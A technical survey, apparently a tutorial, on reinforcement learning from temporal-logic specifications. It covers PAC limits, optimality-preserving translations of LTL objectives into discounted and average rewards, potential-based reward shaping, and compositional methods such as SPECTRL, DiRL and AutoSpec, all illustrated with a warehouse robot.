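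Now let n₁ = n and n₂ = n². Suppose a policy always returns to the shelf, and the expected time to the next visit is at most M steps from any state. Yang shows that κₙ wrongly fails the policy's trajectory with probability at most about (1 + M)n₁/n₂ = (1 + M)/n, which goes to zero as n grows. If the robot instead stops visiting the shelf, κₙ fails the trajectory once n is large enough for a starting point to fall after the last visit. Yang proves that the same condition, n₂/n₁ growing without limit, is enough for every LTL formula that needs two limits.

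The lever environments show why there is no stopping rule. Suppose the wrong lever locks the robot away from the shelf with probability one in a million on each two-step round trip. The policy of always pulling that lever has value 0 under G F shelfA. But under κₙ it scores within 0.01 of the best policy until n reaches about 20,000, so a learner with that tolerance may return it for any smaller n. If the probability were lower, this threshold would be higher.

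The policy set must be finite for a different reason. For every n, some policy visits the shelf regularly until step n² and then stays in the hall forever. It scores perfectly under κₙ but fails G F shelfA. If all such policies were allowed, the learner could return a failing one at every n. A fixed finite set contains only finitely many of them, and κₙ eventually rules out each one.

Yang argues that the guarantee is still worth having, because without it, more training may only make the robot better at the wrong task. To use the guarantee, the designer needs an algorithm that finds a near-best policy within the chosen set for each κₙ. Such algorithms exist for simulators that can start from any state, but Yang knows of none for general policy sets when the learner can only act and reset.

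## Translate the specification into rewards without changing the best policy

Deadlines and discounted logics change what the manager asked for. If he wants to keep F dock or G F shelfA exactly as written, he can look for rewards whose best policies are also best for the formula, and then use any standard algorithm that maximises rewards. This cannot restore the PAC guarantee, because neither formula is PAC-learnable. The translation must still preserve the best policy, because if the rewards favour the wrong one, even a perfect learner will return it.

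### What the translation has to preserve

Alur and colleagues define an optimality-preserving translation as an algorithm that receives the states, the actions, the start state, the labelling function and a specification φ, and outputs a specification φ′ such that, for all transition probabilities P,

Π_opt(φ′) ⊆ Π_opt(φ).

Here Π_opt(φ) is the set of policies that are best for φ in the environment with probabilities P. The algorithm does not receive P, so a single φ′ has to work for every P. The inclusion is only required in one direction, so the rewards may, for example, favour the fast policies among those certain to reach the dock, but they must never favour a policy that is less likely to reach it.

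### Why discounted rewards fail for reachability

Suppose the robot can get from the hall to the dock in two ways. It can jump across a gap, which takes it to the dock in one step with probability 0.9 and into the pit otherwise. Or it can push at a stuck door, which opens onto the dock with probability 0.01 at each step. Once it starts pushing, it cannot turn back. Pushing eventually succeeds with probability 1, so it is the best policy for F dock.

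Now give the robot a reward of 1 for its first step at the dock, with a discount factor of γ = 0.95. Jumping scores 0.9 · 0.95, or about 0.86. Pushing scores

0.01γ + 0.99 · 0.01γ² + 0.99² · 0.01γ³ + … = 0.01γ/(1 − 0.99γ),

which is about 0.16, so the worse policy wins easily. In general, if the jump works with probability q and each push with probability p, pushing scores higher only if

1 − γ < p(1 − q)/(q(1 − p)).

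| Jump works with probability | Each push works with probability | γ must exceed about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.9989 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.99989 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.9999 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.99999 |

The designer knows neither p nor q, and no γ below 1 is high enough for all of them.

A penalty for falling into the pit does not solve the problem. With γ = 0.95, q = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the penalty must be above about 82 to make the robot push. But if q = 0.9 and the door is welded shut, the robot should jump, and any penalty above 9 makes it push forever.

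Alur and colleagues proved that no other discounted rewards work either. In terms of this example, suppose that some reward machine and some γ were right for all probabilities, and scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. The proof then has three steps:

1. Take the environment where the jump always works and the door never opens. Only jumping reaches the dock, so jumping must score more than pushing, by some amount ε > 0.
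2. Choose a number of steps t so large that γᵗ/(1 − γ) is at most ε/2. All the rewards after step t together are then worth at most half of that lead.
3. Change the probabilities slightly. Let the door open so rarely that it almost certainly stays shut for t steps, and let the jump fail very rarely. The scores change so little that jumping keeps its lead. But pushing now reaches the dock with probability 1, and jumping does not.

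The proof works because the designer fixes the rewards and γ first, and the environment can then be slower than these choices allow for. It does not rely on a reward machine having finitely many states, so it also rules out rewards that depend on the entire history. With small changes, it covers safety objectives as well.

### Changing the environment along with the rewards

The designer can also train the robot in a modified environment, as long as he can simulate it without knowing P. Alur and colleagues call this a step-wise sampling-based reduction. Each state of the modified environment is a real state plus some extra information. At each step, the simulator either changes only the extra information, or calls step(a) once in the real environment and updates the extra information to match the result. The probabilities of these two options do not depend on P. A function then converts policies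 for the modified environment back into policies for the real one. The reduction is optimality-preserving if this function turns every best policy for the new task into a best policy for the old one.

The product MDP is a simple case, in which the extra information is the state of the automaton. A less obvious method is to end runs at random. If a run has a 10% chance of ending at each step, its later rewards are worth the same on average as if they were discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. Alur and colleagues use this to replace several discount factors with one. Suppose the factor is 0.9 in some states and 0.99 in the rest. The new simulator uses 0.99 everywhere, but in the 0.9 states it ends the run with probability 1 − 0.9/0.99, or about 0.09. If the run continues, the simulator multiplies the reward for that step by 1.1 to make up for the times when the run ends.

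### Automata that suit rewards

Several schemes apply this kind of reduction to omega-regular objectives. They need an automaton whose acceptance test is easy to reward. The simplest such test is the Büchi condition, under which some of the automaton's moves are accepting and a trajectory passes if accepting moves occur infinitely often. Deterministic automata with this condition cannot check some omega-regular objectives, such as F G shelfA. To check all of them, deterministic automata need a condition that also forbids some moves from occurring infinitely often.

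Rewards based on such conditions can favor the wrong policy. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gives a counterexample to a 2014 scheme by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues. In warehouse terms, the robot should settle at shelf A or shelf B and never touch the wet floor. From the hall, "go" takes it to either shelf, and from a shelf, "go" takes it to the hall or the wet floor, with equal probability in each case. The best policy is to go once and then rest, which always succeeds. But the automaton lists the two ways of succeeding separately, and the scheme builds its rewards from one of them at a time. If it rewards only shelf A, a robot that lands at shelf B leaves to try for A, and its probability of success falls to 2/3.

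The alternative is to use a Büchi automaton that makes guesses. Guessing can give wrong values in a product MDP, as in the earlier example of guessing a coin toss in advance. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) calls an automaton good for MDPs if its product with any finite MDP gives the correct values.

An automaton for F G shelfA shows how a guess can be harmless. At any time, the robot may declare that it has arrived at shelf A for good. After that, every step at the shelf is an accepting move, and one step elsewhere makes acceptance impossible. The declaration is an extra action in the product. The robot doesn't need to foresee any random event to make it, because it loses nothing by waiting until it has settled at the shelf. If it declares too early, it spoils only that training run. Automata that are deterministic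 after their first accepting move are called limit-deterministic, and the usual constructions produce ones that are good for MDPs.

For a learner, though, every possible guess is another action to try. Standard limit-deterministic automata can allow exponentially many guesses, so Hahn and colleagues construct "slim" automata that allow at most two at a time. Their experiments also suggest that agents learn better when an automaton lets a run recover from a bad guess.

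### Schemes that depend on a parameter

The 2018 scheme of Hahn and colleagues ends runs at random. At each accepting move, the simulator sends the robot to an added target state with probability 1 − ζ, and the robot's only aim is to reach that state. A trajectory with infinitely many accepting moves reaches it with probability 1, but one with only k accepting moves reaches it with probability 1 − ζᵏ, even though it fails the original objective and should score 0.

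This error can change which policy is best. Suppose that the objective is G F shelfA and that the robot must choose between two wings of the warehouse. In the left wing, a gate gives it permanent access to shelf A with probability 0.6 and locks it out otherwise. In the right wing, an old lift takes it to shelf A, but after each visit the lift breaks for good with probability c. The left wing is worth 0.6 and the right wing 0. The scheme gives the left wing its correct score of 0.6, but gives the right wing

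(1 − ζ)/(1 − ζ + ζc).

For ζ = 0.99, this is 0.50 if c = 0.01, which leaves the left wing ahead. If c = 0.001, it is 0.91, and the order is wrong. The right order then requires ζ above about 0.9985, and an even higher ζ if c is smaller.

Hahn and colleagues prove that a high enough ζ always exists. A memoryless policy's score exceeds its true probability of success by at most (1 − ζ)f, where f is the expected number of accepting moves before the robot enters a set of states that it never leaves. Because there are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, there is a gap g between the best probability of success and the next best. The scheme picks a best policy whenever (1 − ζ)f is less than g for the policy with the largest f. In the lift example with c = 0.001, f is 1,000 and g is 0.6, so any ζ above 0.9994 is enough. But f and g both depend on P, so the designer can't calculate them.

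One exception is when some policy succeeds with probability 1. Every ζ between 0 and 1 then works, because only policies that are certain to succeed can score 1.

Under this scheme, the learner gets no reward until a run reaches the target, which takes a long time if ζ is close to 1. *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues) instead gives a reward of 1 at every accepting move, whether or not the run then ends. This multiplies every policy's score by 1/(1 − ζ), so the ranking stays the same, but the totals vary a lot from run to run. A second version lets the run continue and gives 1 for the first accepting move, ζ for the second, ζ² for the third and so on. It has the same expected total and less variation, but the learning algorithm must be able to discount at some moves and not others.

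Bozkurt and colleagues use two discount factors. In accepting states, the robot receives a reward of 1 − γ_B and the discount factor is γ_B. In all other states, the reward is zero and the discount factor is γ. They require that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) go to zero as γ approaches 1. Setting 1 − γ_B to the square root of 1 − γ, for example, meets this condition. They prove that every policy's score then approaches its probability of satisfying the objective as γ approaches 1.

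A comparison that Hahn and colleagues make in their 2018 paper shows why one factor is not enough. One policy makes an accepting move every ten steps without fail. Another makes one at every step with probability 0.5, and otherwise never makes any. The first is clearly better for the objective:

| Discount factors | Every ten steps, for certain | Every step, with probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 in all states | 0.10 | 0.5 |
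| γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.9999 | 0.92 | 0.5 |

Raising the single factor towards 1 would not help, since the first policy's score would approach 0.1. With two factors, the steps between accepting states barely lower a policy's score. In their paper on reward schemes, Hahn and colleagues nevertheless report that a single factor usually works well in practice. They also show that their scheme matches that of Bozkurt and colleagues once one adds the ordinary discounting that Q-learning uses. In their account, the smaller factor makes the rewards faithful to the objective, and the larger one only helps the algorithm converge.

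The scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues needs γ to exceed a threshold, which, as Alur and colleagues point out, depends on P here too. People usually choose a large default value and hope that it is high enough. Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, criticise earlier work for proving only that suitable parameters exist, or for giving needlessly strict bounds on them. Their scheme adds a counter of accepting states to the product and has better bounds, but using them still requires some knowledge of the environment.

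### Why near-best policies can be bad

Even with γ above the threshold, a learner may return the wrong policy, because learners usually find only near-best ones. In the jump-or-push example, γ = 0.999 ranks the two policies correctly, but their scores are 0.899 for jumping and 0.909 for pushing. A learner with a tolerance of 0.01 may return either. If it returns jumping, the robot loses 0.01 in reward and 0.1 in its probability of reaching the dock.

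Hahn and colleagues met this problem in an experiment for their 2018 paper. In an environment with 41 states, the robot chose between two routes. The first had accepting moves all along it but led to a place where they stopped. The second had none until it reached a place where they went on forever. The second route was certain to succeed, so it was the only best choice for every ζ. But for ζ close to 0, Q-learning rated the two routes equally after 20,000 training runs of 80 steps. The learned policy chose at random between equally rated actions, so it succeeded with probability 0.5. This probability jumped to 1 once ζ was large enough for the algorithm to distinguish the routes. If ζ = 0.5, a failing route with 20 accepting moves scores 1 − 0.5²⁰, within a millionth of the score for certain success.

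Alur and colleagues call a reduction robust if, for every environment and every ε > 0, there is an ε′ > 0 such that every ε′-optimal policy for the new task converts into an ε-optimal policy for the old one. Because ε′ may depend on P, robustness is a weaker requirement than a PAC guarantee. Even so, they prove that no robust step-wise reduction exists from safety objectives to discounted rewards.

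The proof uses an environment in which a tiny change in probabilities reverses what the robot should do. The objective is G ¬wet, and the robot can stay in the hall or leap over the wet floor. Suppose the hall is safe and the leap always lands in the wet. Staying is worth 1 and leaping is worth 0. Now suppose the robot slips in the hall with a small probability d at every step, and the leap lands on a dry spot with probability d. If the robot stays forever, it eventually slips, so staying is worth 0. The best policy is to leap at once, which is worth d.

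Suppose a robust reduction exists. It does not depend on P, so it converts both versions in the same way, and the transition probabilities of the two converted environments differ by at most d. Because rewards are discounted, a small enough d hardly affects any policy's score, so the best policy for the converted slippery hall is ε′-optimal in the converted safe hall. By robustness, this policy converts into one that is ε-optimal when the hall is safe. But it must also convert into the best policy for the slippery hall, which is to leap at once. Leaping at once is worth 0 when the hall is safe, which contradicts ε-optimality for any ε below 1.

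The same reasoning applies if the new simulator can take several real steps for each simulated step, up to a fixed limit. Alur and colleagues left open whether a robust reduction exists without such a limit. Even if one does, it would be hard to use, because a single simulated step could require arbitrarily many real steps.

### Average rewards

A limit average ignores any finite delay, so it gives jumping no advantage over pushing. For F dock, as for the errand earlier, a machine can give a reward of 1 at every step once the task is done. For G ¬wet, it can give 1 at every step until wet first becomes true, and 0 from then on. Each policy's average reward then equals its probability of satisfying the formula, so Alur and colleagues conclude that reachability and safety do have optimality-preserving translations into average rewards.

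G F shelfA is harder, because average rewards depend on how often something happens. If the machine gives a reward of 1 for each step at the shelf, a robot that visits every 1,000 steps averages 0.001. Continuing the reward for 50 steps after each visit would raise the average only to about 0.05. Alur and colleagues prove that every finite machine has this problem if it reads only the labels, meaning which propositions are true. Such a machine has to give a higher average reward to a robot that is always at the shelf than to one that is never there. During a long enough absence, the machine's states start to repeat, and from then on it gives rewards at the same rate as for a robot that is never there. A robot with very long gaps between visits therefore averages hardly more than that rate. Its average is lower than that of a robot that stays at the shelf forever with probability 0.99 and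 otherwise never visits, even though only the first robot is certain to satisfy the formula.

This left open whether a machine that also reads states and actions could do better. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation to Average Rewards* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) proved that it can, for all omega-regular objectives.

They first show why the machine needs memory, with the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The car can idle on the road or drive to the station, and from the station it returns to the road. Under an ordinary reward function, a car that visits once and then idles forever gets the same average reward as one that only idles, namely the reward for one step of idling. No ordinary reward function can therefore make visiting once better than never visiting, even if its designer knows P. A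 reward machine can, by using separate states for no visits, one visit and more than one, and giving a reward of 1 for each step in the one-visit state.

For other objectives, Le and colleagues begin with the case where the designer knows which moves are possible but not how likely they are. The designer can then form the product MDP and find its accepting end components. But rewarding a robot for every step inside an accepting end component is not enough, because the robot can stay there without satisfying the objective, as in the earlier example of the two-shelf demand.

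Le and colleagues therefore use simple accepting end components, in which each state has exactly one allowed action. If the robot follows these actions, it visits every state of the component infinitely often with probability 1. Every accepting end component contains a simple one, which can be found by deleting surplus actions. The machine gives a reward of 1 for each step in a chosen simple component, but once the robot deviates from the allowed action, it gives no further reward. The robot receives a reward for every step to shelf A and back, so long gaps between visits no longer lower the average.

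Under this machine, every trajectory averages either 0 or 1, and Le and colleagues prove two facts:

- No policy has an average reward above its probability of satisfying the objective.
- For every policy, there is another whose average reward is at least as high as the first policy's probability of satisfying the objective.

The highest average reward therefore equals the highest probability of success, V*. A policy whose average reward is within ε of V* succeeds with probability at least V* − ε, so the translation is robust, with ε′ = ε. Some good policies still receive a low average reward. For example, a robot that varies its route between visits to shelf A may satisfy G F shelfA with certainty and still average 0. The definition allows this because it requires inclusion in only one direction.

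This does not conflict with the theorem that rules out robust reductions to discounted rewards. That theorem relies on small changes in P hardly affecting discounted scores. Such changes can completely change average rewards, just as they change the probability of satisfying G ¬wet.

### When the possible moves are unknown

In the general case, the designer does not know which moves are possible. Le and colleagues' machine also stores every move that the robot has made in the product so far. It searches for simple accepting end components as if no other moves existed, and gives a reward of 1 for each step in one of them. If the robot deviates from the allowed action, the rewards stop, but they can resume after the robot discovers a new move.

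In the petrol-station example, the machine has recorded no moves at first and gives no reward. After the car has visited the station once and then idled for one step, the machine has recorded a complete loop that satisfies the objective, and it gives a reward of 1 for every further step of idling. If the car goes back to the station, it leaves this loop and never receives a reward again, because there is no other accepting loop.

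The machine may reward a loop that only looks closed because the robot has not yet seen a rare way out of it, but this does no lasting harm. If the robot keeps following the loop, it repeats each of the loop's actions infinitely often, so with probability 1 it eventually sees every possible way out. The machine then stops treating the loop as closed, and the rewards it gave earlier don't affect the limit average. They would affect a discounted sum, which gives early rewards the most weight.

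The drawback is that the machine can be much larger than the automaton. The two are about the same size when the designer knows the possible moves, but otherwise the machine needs a separate state for each set of moves that the robot might have seen, and the number of such sets is exponential in the size of the product. Even two places, two actions and three automaton states give 24 conceivable moves and up to 2²⁴, or about 17 million, sets. The car can produce only a few of them, but in larger environments the product could be far too big to learn from.

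### Learning average rewards through discounted ones

Turning the translation into a learning method requires an algorithm for average rewards. According to Le and colleagues, the existing convergence proofs all relied on assumptions about the environment, such as the robot being able to get from any state to any other. Those assumptions generally fail in the product. For example, the machine for the petrol station can never return from "more than one visit" to "one visit".

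Their own algorithm solves a series of discounted problems. In round k, it runs a PAC algorithm for discounted rewards with

- discount factor γ = 1 − 1/k,
- tolerance ε = 1/k, and
- probability of failure δ = 1/k².

For γ close to 1, a policy's discounted total is roughly its average reward divided by 1 − γ, which here is k times the average. If two policies average 1 and 0.9, their totals in round 1,000 differ by about 100, while the tolerance is only 0.001. There are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so from some round on, every policy within the tolerance has the best possible average. The learner can still fail in some rounds, but the failure probabilities 1/k² add up to less than 2, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. Eventually, every round returns an exactly optimal policy.

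Nobody can tell when that point has come, because it depends on the gap between the best average and the next best, which in turn depends on the transition probabilities P. Le and colleagues prove convergence in the limit, and the finitary theorem rules out a PAC guarantee for most of these objectives. As they present it, the algorithm starts afresh in each round, but they suggest keeping the estimates of P from earlier rounds to save samples.

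Their results answer two questions that Alur and colleagues had left open. LTL objectives have an optimality-preserving translation into reward machines with average rewards, and algorithms can learn all LTL and omega-regular objectives in the limit without prior knowledge of P. (Palasamudram and colleagues reach the second conclusion without using rewards.) Combined with the product construction, the translation also settles a third question by giving a step-wise sampling-based reduction from LTL to ordinary average rewards that does not depend on P.

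More recently, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) gave up some generality for a more practical method in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*. They consider only absolute liveness objectives, which a trajectory still satisfies if any finite beginning is added to it. G F shelfA is one, and G ¬wet is not. They also assume that the robot can get from any state of the environment to any other, which rules out pits. Under these conditions their method converges, and the learner can translate the specification into rewards as it learns. In their experiments, the method worked better than competing methods based on discounting.

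## Shape the rewards so that learning is fast enough

A translation can preserve the best policies and still be hard to learn from, because the robot may have to finish the whole task before it gets any reward. Suppose it must visit five stations in a fixed order, and a wrong visit ends the run. An untrained robot that picks stations at random completes only one run in 5⁵ = 3,125, and it gets no reward for the others, however many stations it reached correctly. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards so that the robot gets feedback sooner.

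Rewarding an agent for progress towards its goal, the obvious way to speed up learning, can backfire. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes how Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

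### Bonuses that cancel out

Suppose reaching the dock is worth 1, and the manager adds a bonus of 1 for each entry to a checkpoint on the way. With γ = 0.9, a robot that steps into the checkpoint and out again forever collects

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81),

or about 5.3. A robot that enters the checkpoint once and reaches the dock on the next step collects only 1 + 0.9 = 1.9.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives each state a number, and adds

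F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from s to s′. Let Φ be 1 at the checkpoint and 0 elsewhere. Entering the checkpoint then earns a bonus of 0.9, and leaving it costs 1. The cost comes one step later, so it counts as 0.9, and the loop sums to 0. The robot that goes on to the dock also pays 1 for leaving the checkpoint, so its total is 0.9, the same as without any shaping.

The proof that this always works takes one line. Over the first T steps, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

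(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. As T grows, γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero, so shaping changes the total of every trajectory by −Φ(s₀). All policies start in s₀, so all their values shift by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Near-best policies also stay near-best, with exactly the same shortfall.

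If runs can end, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains, so the designer must set Φ to zero in every final state, including failure states.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any added reward that is not a difference of potentials may make a suboptimal policy look best. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that this proof relies on a condition on the possible transitions, and later work weakened that condition.

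The theorem holds for any potential, but some help much more than others. The ideal choice is Φ(s) = V*(s), the best value attainable from s. The expected shaped reward is then zero for a best action and negative for any other, so the robot only has to look one step ahead. A designer who knew V* would not need to train the robot, but a rough estimate of V* can still help.

### Potentials from the automaton

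An automaton offers such an estimate, because it shows how much of the task remains. Take the errand "shelf A, then the dock" from earlier, with a reward of 1 on completion. From (hall, 0), where the robot has yet to visit the shelf, the shortest way to finish takes three steps. It takes four from (dock, 0), two from (shelf A, 1) and one from (hall, 1). Let Φ be minus this distance, and zero once the errand is done. With γ = 0.9, the rewards become:

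| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| (hall, 0) to (shelf A, 1) | 0 | 1.2 |
| (hall, 0) to (dock, 0) | 0 | −0.6 |
| slip and stay in (hall, 0) | 0 | 0.3 |
| (shelf A, 1) to (hall, 1) | 0 | 1.1 |
| (hall, 1) to (shelf A, 1) | 0 | −0.8 |
| slip and stay in (hall, 1) | 0 | 0.1 |
| (hall, 1) to (dock, 2) | 1 | 2 |

The robot now learns from its first move that it should go to the shelf before the dock. The quickest run scores 1.2 + 0.9 · 1.1 + 0.81 · 2 = 3.81, which is its original 0.81 plus 3. A robot that stays in the hall forever also gains 3, so the shaping gives it no advantage.

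Computing these distances requires a map of the possible moves. If the map is out of date, the potential may mislead the robot for a while, but it doesn't change the best policy. A designer without a map can compute a potential from the reward machine alone. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the machine as a small environment in which the agent can choose any transition. They compute the best discounted value of each machine state and use the negative of that value as the potential.

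In their coffee task with γ = 0.9, this gives the robot 0.09 for each step before it has the coffee and 0.1 for each step afterwards. If the robot breaks a decoration, the run ends and it immediately receives 0.9 or 1, because final states have potential zero. A robot that wandered forever would collect the same discounted total over many steps, so the shaped rewards still rank behaviours correctly, although a learner that has seen only a few steps may not have learned this ranking yet.

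The distance to acceptance can also guide the robot's exploration without changing the rewards. Kantaros and Wang (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Objectives*, first delete automaton transitions that are physically impossible, such as those that require the robot to be in two places at once. They then count the transitions from each state to an accepting one. When their learner explores, it sometimes picks a random action and sometimes the action that seems most likely to bring the automaton closer to acceptance. It estimates this likelihood from a rough model of the environment that it builds as it learns. An inaccurate model may waste some exploration, but it does not change the objective.

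### What the guarantee covers

Shaping preserves the best policies of the original reward. If the wrong policy is already optimal under that reward, as can happen with discounted rewards for F dock, it remains optimal by the same margin after shaping. The designer therefore has to translate the specification into a reward correctly before adding shaping.

Shaping also doesn't avoid the lower bound on samples. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping whose initial estimates are higher by Φ. Shaping therefore gives the learner a first guess. In the lever environments, a failed pull earns the same shaped reward whichever lever the robot pulled, so the bound still applies.

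The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning either, and the evidence on speed is mixed. Toro Icarte and colleagues found that their automatic shaping helped ordinary Q-learning on two grids but made every method worse in a simulation with continuous movement, where one neural network had to learn ten tasks. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared potential-based and ordinary shaping for a humanoid robot and found that learning was only marginally faster with potential-based rewards. However, these rewards were much less sensitive to their scale, as one would expect from the theorem, since any multiple of a potential is also a potential.

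### Shaping average rewards

For average rewards, the designer drops γ and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s). After n steps, the added rewards sum to Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). This sum stays bounded, so its average per step goes to zero and every policy keeps its original average reward. The machines of Le and colleagues translate omega-regular objectives into average rewards, so a designer can add such potentials to them without losing the translation's guarantees.

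Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, let the potential depend on the action as well, so that a designer can recommend actions directly. They add

F(s, a, s′) = Φ(s′, a*) − Φ(s, a),

where a* is the best action in s′ for the original task. For a policy that always takes the best action, the terms cancel as before. For other policies they need not cancel, so the best policy for the shaped rewards may be wrong. Jiang and colleagues therefore have the learner estimate Q̂(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, a), where Q* measures how good each action is in the original task. It then chooses the action with the highest Q̂(s, a) + Φ(s, a), which recovers the original best policy. The learner does not know a* in advance, so it uses its current estimate.

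Their potentials come from a temporal formula that serves as advice. For example, a cleaning robot earns rewards for finding rubbish, and its owner advises it to "always stay in the kitchen". An algorithm finds the state-action pairs from which the robot is certain not to violate the formula and gives them a high potential. All other pairs get a lower potential, which decreases the farther the robot is from the kitchen.

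Jiang and colleagues compared this shaping with shielding, which blocks any action that violates the formula. When all the rubbish was in the kitchen, the shielded robot did well from the start, the shaped robot soon caught up, and both learned much faster than a robot without advice. When there was also rubbish in the corridor, the shaped robot learned to clean there too, but the shielded robot never found that rubbish. These results are averages over 100 runs. Shaping is unsuitable when the formula is a requirement, because the robot may learn to ignore the advice. A manager who must keep the robot off the wet floor should instead put G ¬wet into the objective.

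### Learning about every machine state at once

A reward machine also lets the robot learn more from each step. Suppose the robot goes from the hall to the dock before it has visited shelf A. With ordinary learning on the product MDP, it would learn only that going right doesn't help in (hall, 0). Because the robot knows the reward machine, it can also work out that the same move from (hall, 1) would have completed the errand and earned a reward of 1, so it can learn how to finish the errand before it has visited shelf A.

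Toro Icarte and colleagues use each move to update the learner's estimates for every machine state. When action a takes the robot from s to s′, the learner looks up the reward and next machine state that the move would have produced from each machine state u, and updates its estimate for taking a in (s, u). These counterfactual updates are correct because the machine's state doesn't affect how the environment changes. With Q-learning, the learner still converges in the limit to the best policy for the machine's discounted rewards. The method requires one update per machine state at every step, and it provides no information about places the robot has not visited.

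Counterfactual updates can help a lot. In one experiment, a simulated running robot had 1,000 time steps to go back and forth between two points as often as possible. With counterfactual updates, it learned to complete about nine laps. Without them, the same algorithm was still no better than random after 30 million steps of training. But when the task was to pass a chain of points and the only large reward came at the last one, the updates helped only a little and unreliably, because replaying the robot's experience with a different machine state rarely turned up a reward that it had not already found.

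For that second task, a hierarchical method worked best. It learns a separate policy for each transition of the machine, with a bonus for completing the transition, and a higher-level policy that chooses between them. But in the back-and-forth task, it completed only about six laps. Each transition's policy drove the robot at full speed to its own target and overshot, so the next policy had to turn the robot around. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that the method can settle on a suboptimal policy for this reason, no matter how long it trains.

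### Splitting a formula into subtasks

Some specification languages make this kind of decomposition easy. SPECTRL, which *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* introduced, has four constructions:

- achieve b: reach a state where b is true.
- φ ensuring b: carry out φ while b stays true.
- φ₁; φ₂: carry out φ₁, then φ₂.
- φ₁ or φ₂: carry out either one.

In SPECTRL, the errand on a dry floor is written `(achieve shelfA; achieve dock) ensuring ¬wet`. A trajectory satisfies a SPECTRL formula as soon as one of its finite prefixes does, so every such formula is a guarantee objective. The language can't express "visit both shelves forever", and the errand formula still holds if the robot steps onto the wet floor after finishing. Even with these restrictions, `achieve dock` means the same as `F dock`, so SPECTRL formulas are not PAC-learnable in general unless the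 designer also limits the number of steps.

*A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) describes the original SPECTRL tool, which builds a finite-state monitor from the formula and uses it to assign shaped rewards. In their tutorial, Jothimurugan and colleagues describe such rewards as measuring how robustly a run satisfies the formula, with every successful run scoring higher than every failed one. This ordering does not guarantee that the policy with the highest average reward is the one most likely to succeed. If success scores 10, a near miss 9 and a complete failure 0, a policy that always just misses averages 9, while one that succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise fails completely averages 8.

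*Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) introduces DiRL, an algorithm that splits a task into subtasks instead of combining everything into one reward. DiRL turns the formula into a graph whose size grows only linearly with the formula. Each node is a region the robot may have to reach, and each edge is the subtask of getting from one region to another safely. DiRL trains a separate neural network for each edge it needs.

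Suppose the robot must go from A to B by way of either corner C₁ or corner C₂, and the trained networks succeed with these probabilities:

| Route | First edge | Second edge | Whole route | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| through C₁ | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| through C₂ | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 2.35 |

A short-sighted learner would choose C₂, because it is easier to reach. DiRL gives each edge the length −log p, where p is its success probability. Adding these lengths corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest route is the one most likely to succeed. DiRL finds it with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths. It trains an edge only when the search reaches it, which saves effort and means the robot has already learned to get to where the edge starts. Training the step from C₁ to B has to start from the places in C₁ where the robot will actually arrive,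 and these depend on how it learned to get there.

In experiments, the number of samples DiRL needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the formula, while the other methods soon failed as formulas grew. However, DiRL maximises a lower bound on the probability of success, so the policy it finds may not be the best one. For example, the network for the first edge is trained to enter C₁ at any point, even one from which B is hard to reach. Part of the method also assumes that training can restart from any state the robot has already visited, which is easy in a simulator but not with a physical robot.

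### Repairing formulas that are too coarse

Regions with bad spots in them are one reason why a logically correct formula can be hard to learn from. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, built AutoSpec to repair such formulas automatically. It looks for edges of the SPECTRL graph on which the trained policy succeeds too rarely, examines sample runs, and tries several changes in turn. In tests that each isolated one problem, success rates rose considerably:

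| Problem | Repair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the goal region is a trap | keep only the part that successful runs reached | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest way leads through a dangerous passage | forbid the area where runs failed | 30% | 75% |
| The way is too long to learn at once | add a waypoint halfway along successful runs | 20% | 90% |
| The goal is out of reach from some starting points | keep only the starting points that worked | 40% | 80% |

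If none of these helps, AutoSpec looks for a detour through other regions of the graph.

Ambadkar and colleagues proved that any trajectory that satisfies the repaired formula also satisfies the original, so a policy that satisfies the repaired formula with probability 0.8 satisfies the original with probability at least 0.8. Unlike potential-based shaping, the repair may exclude the original's best policy, because the repaired formula is stricter.

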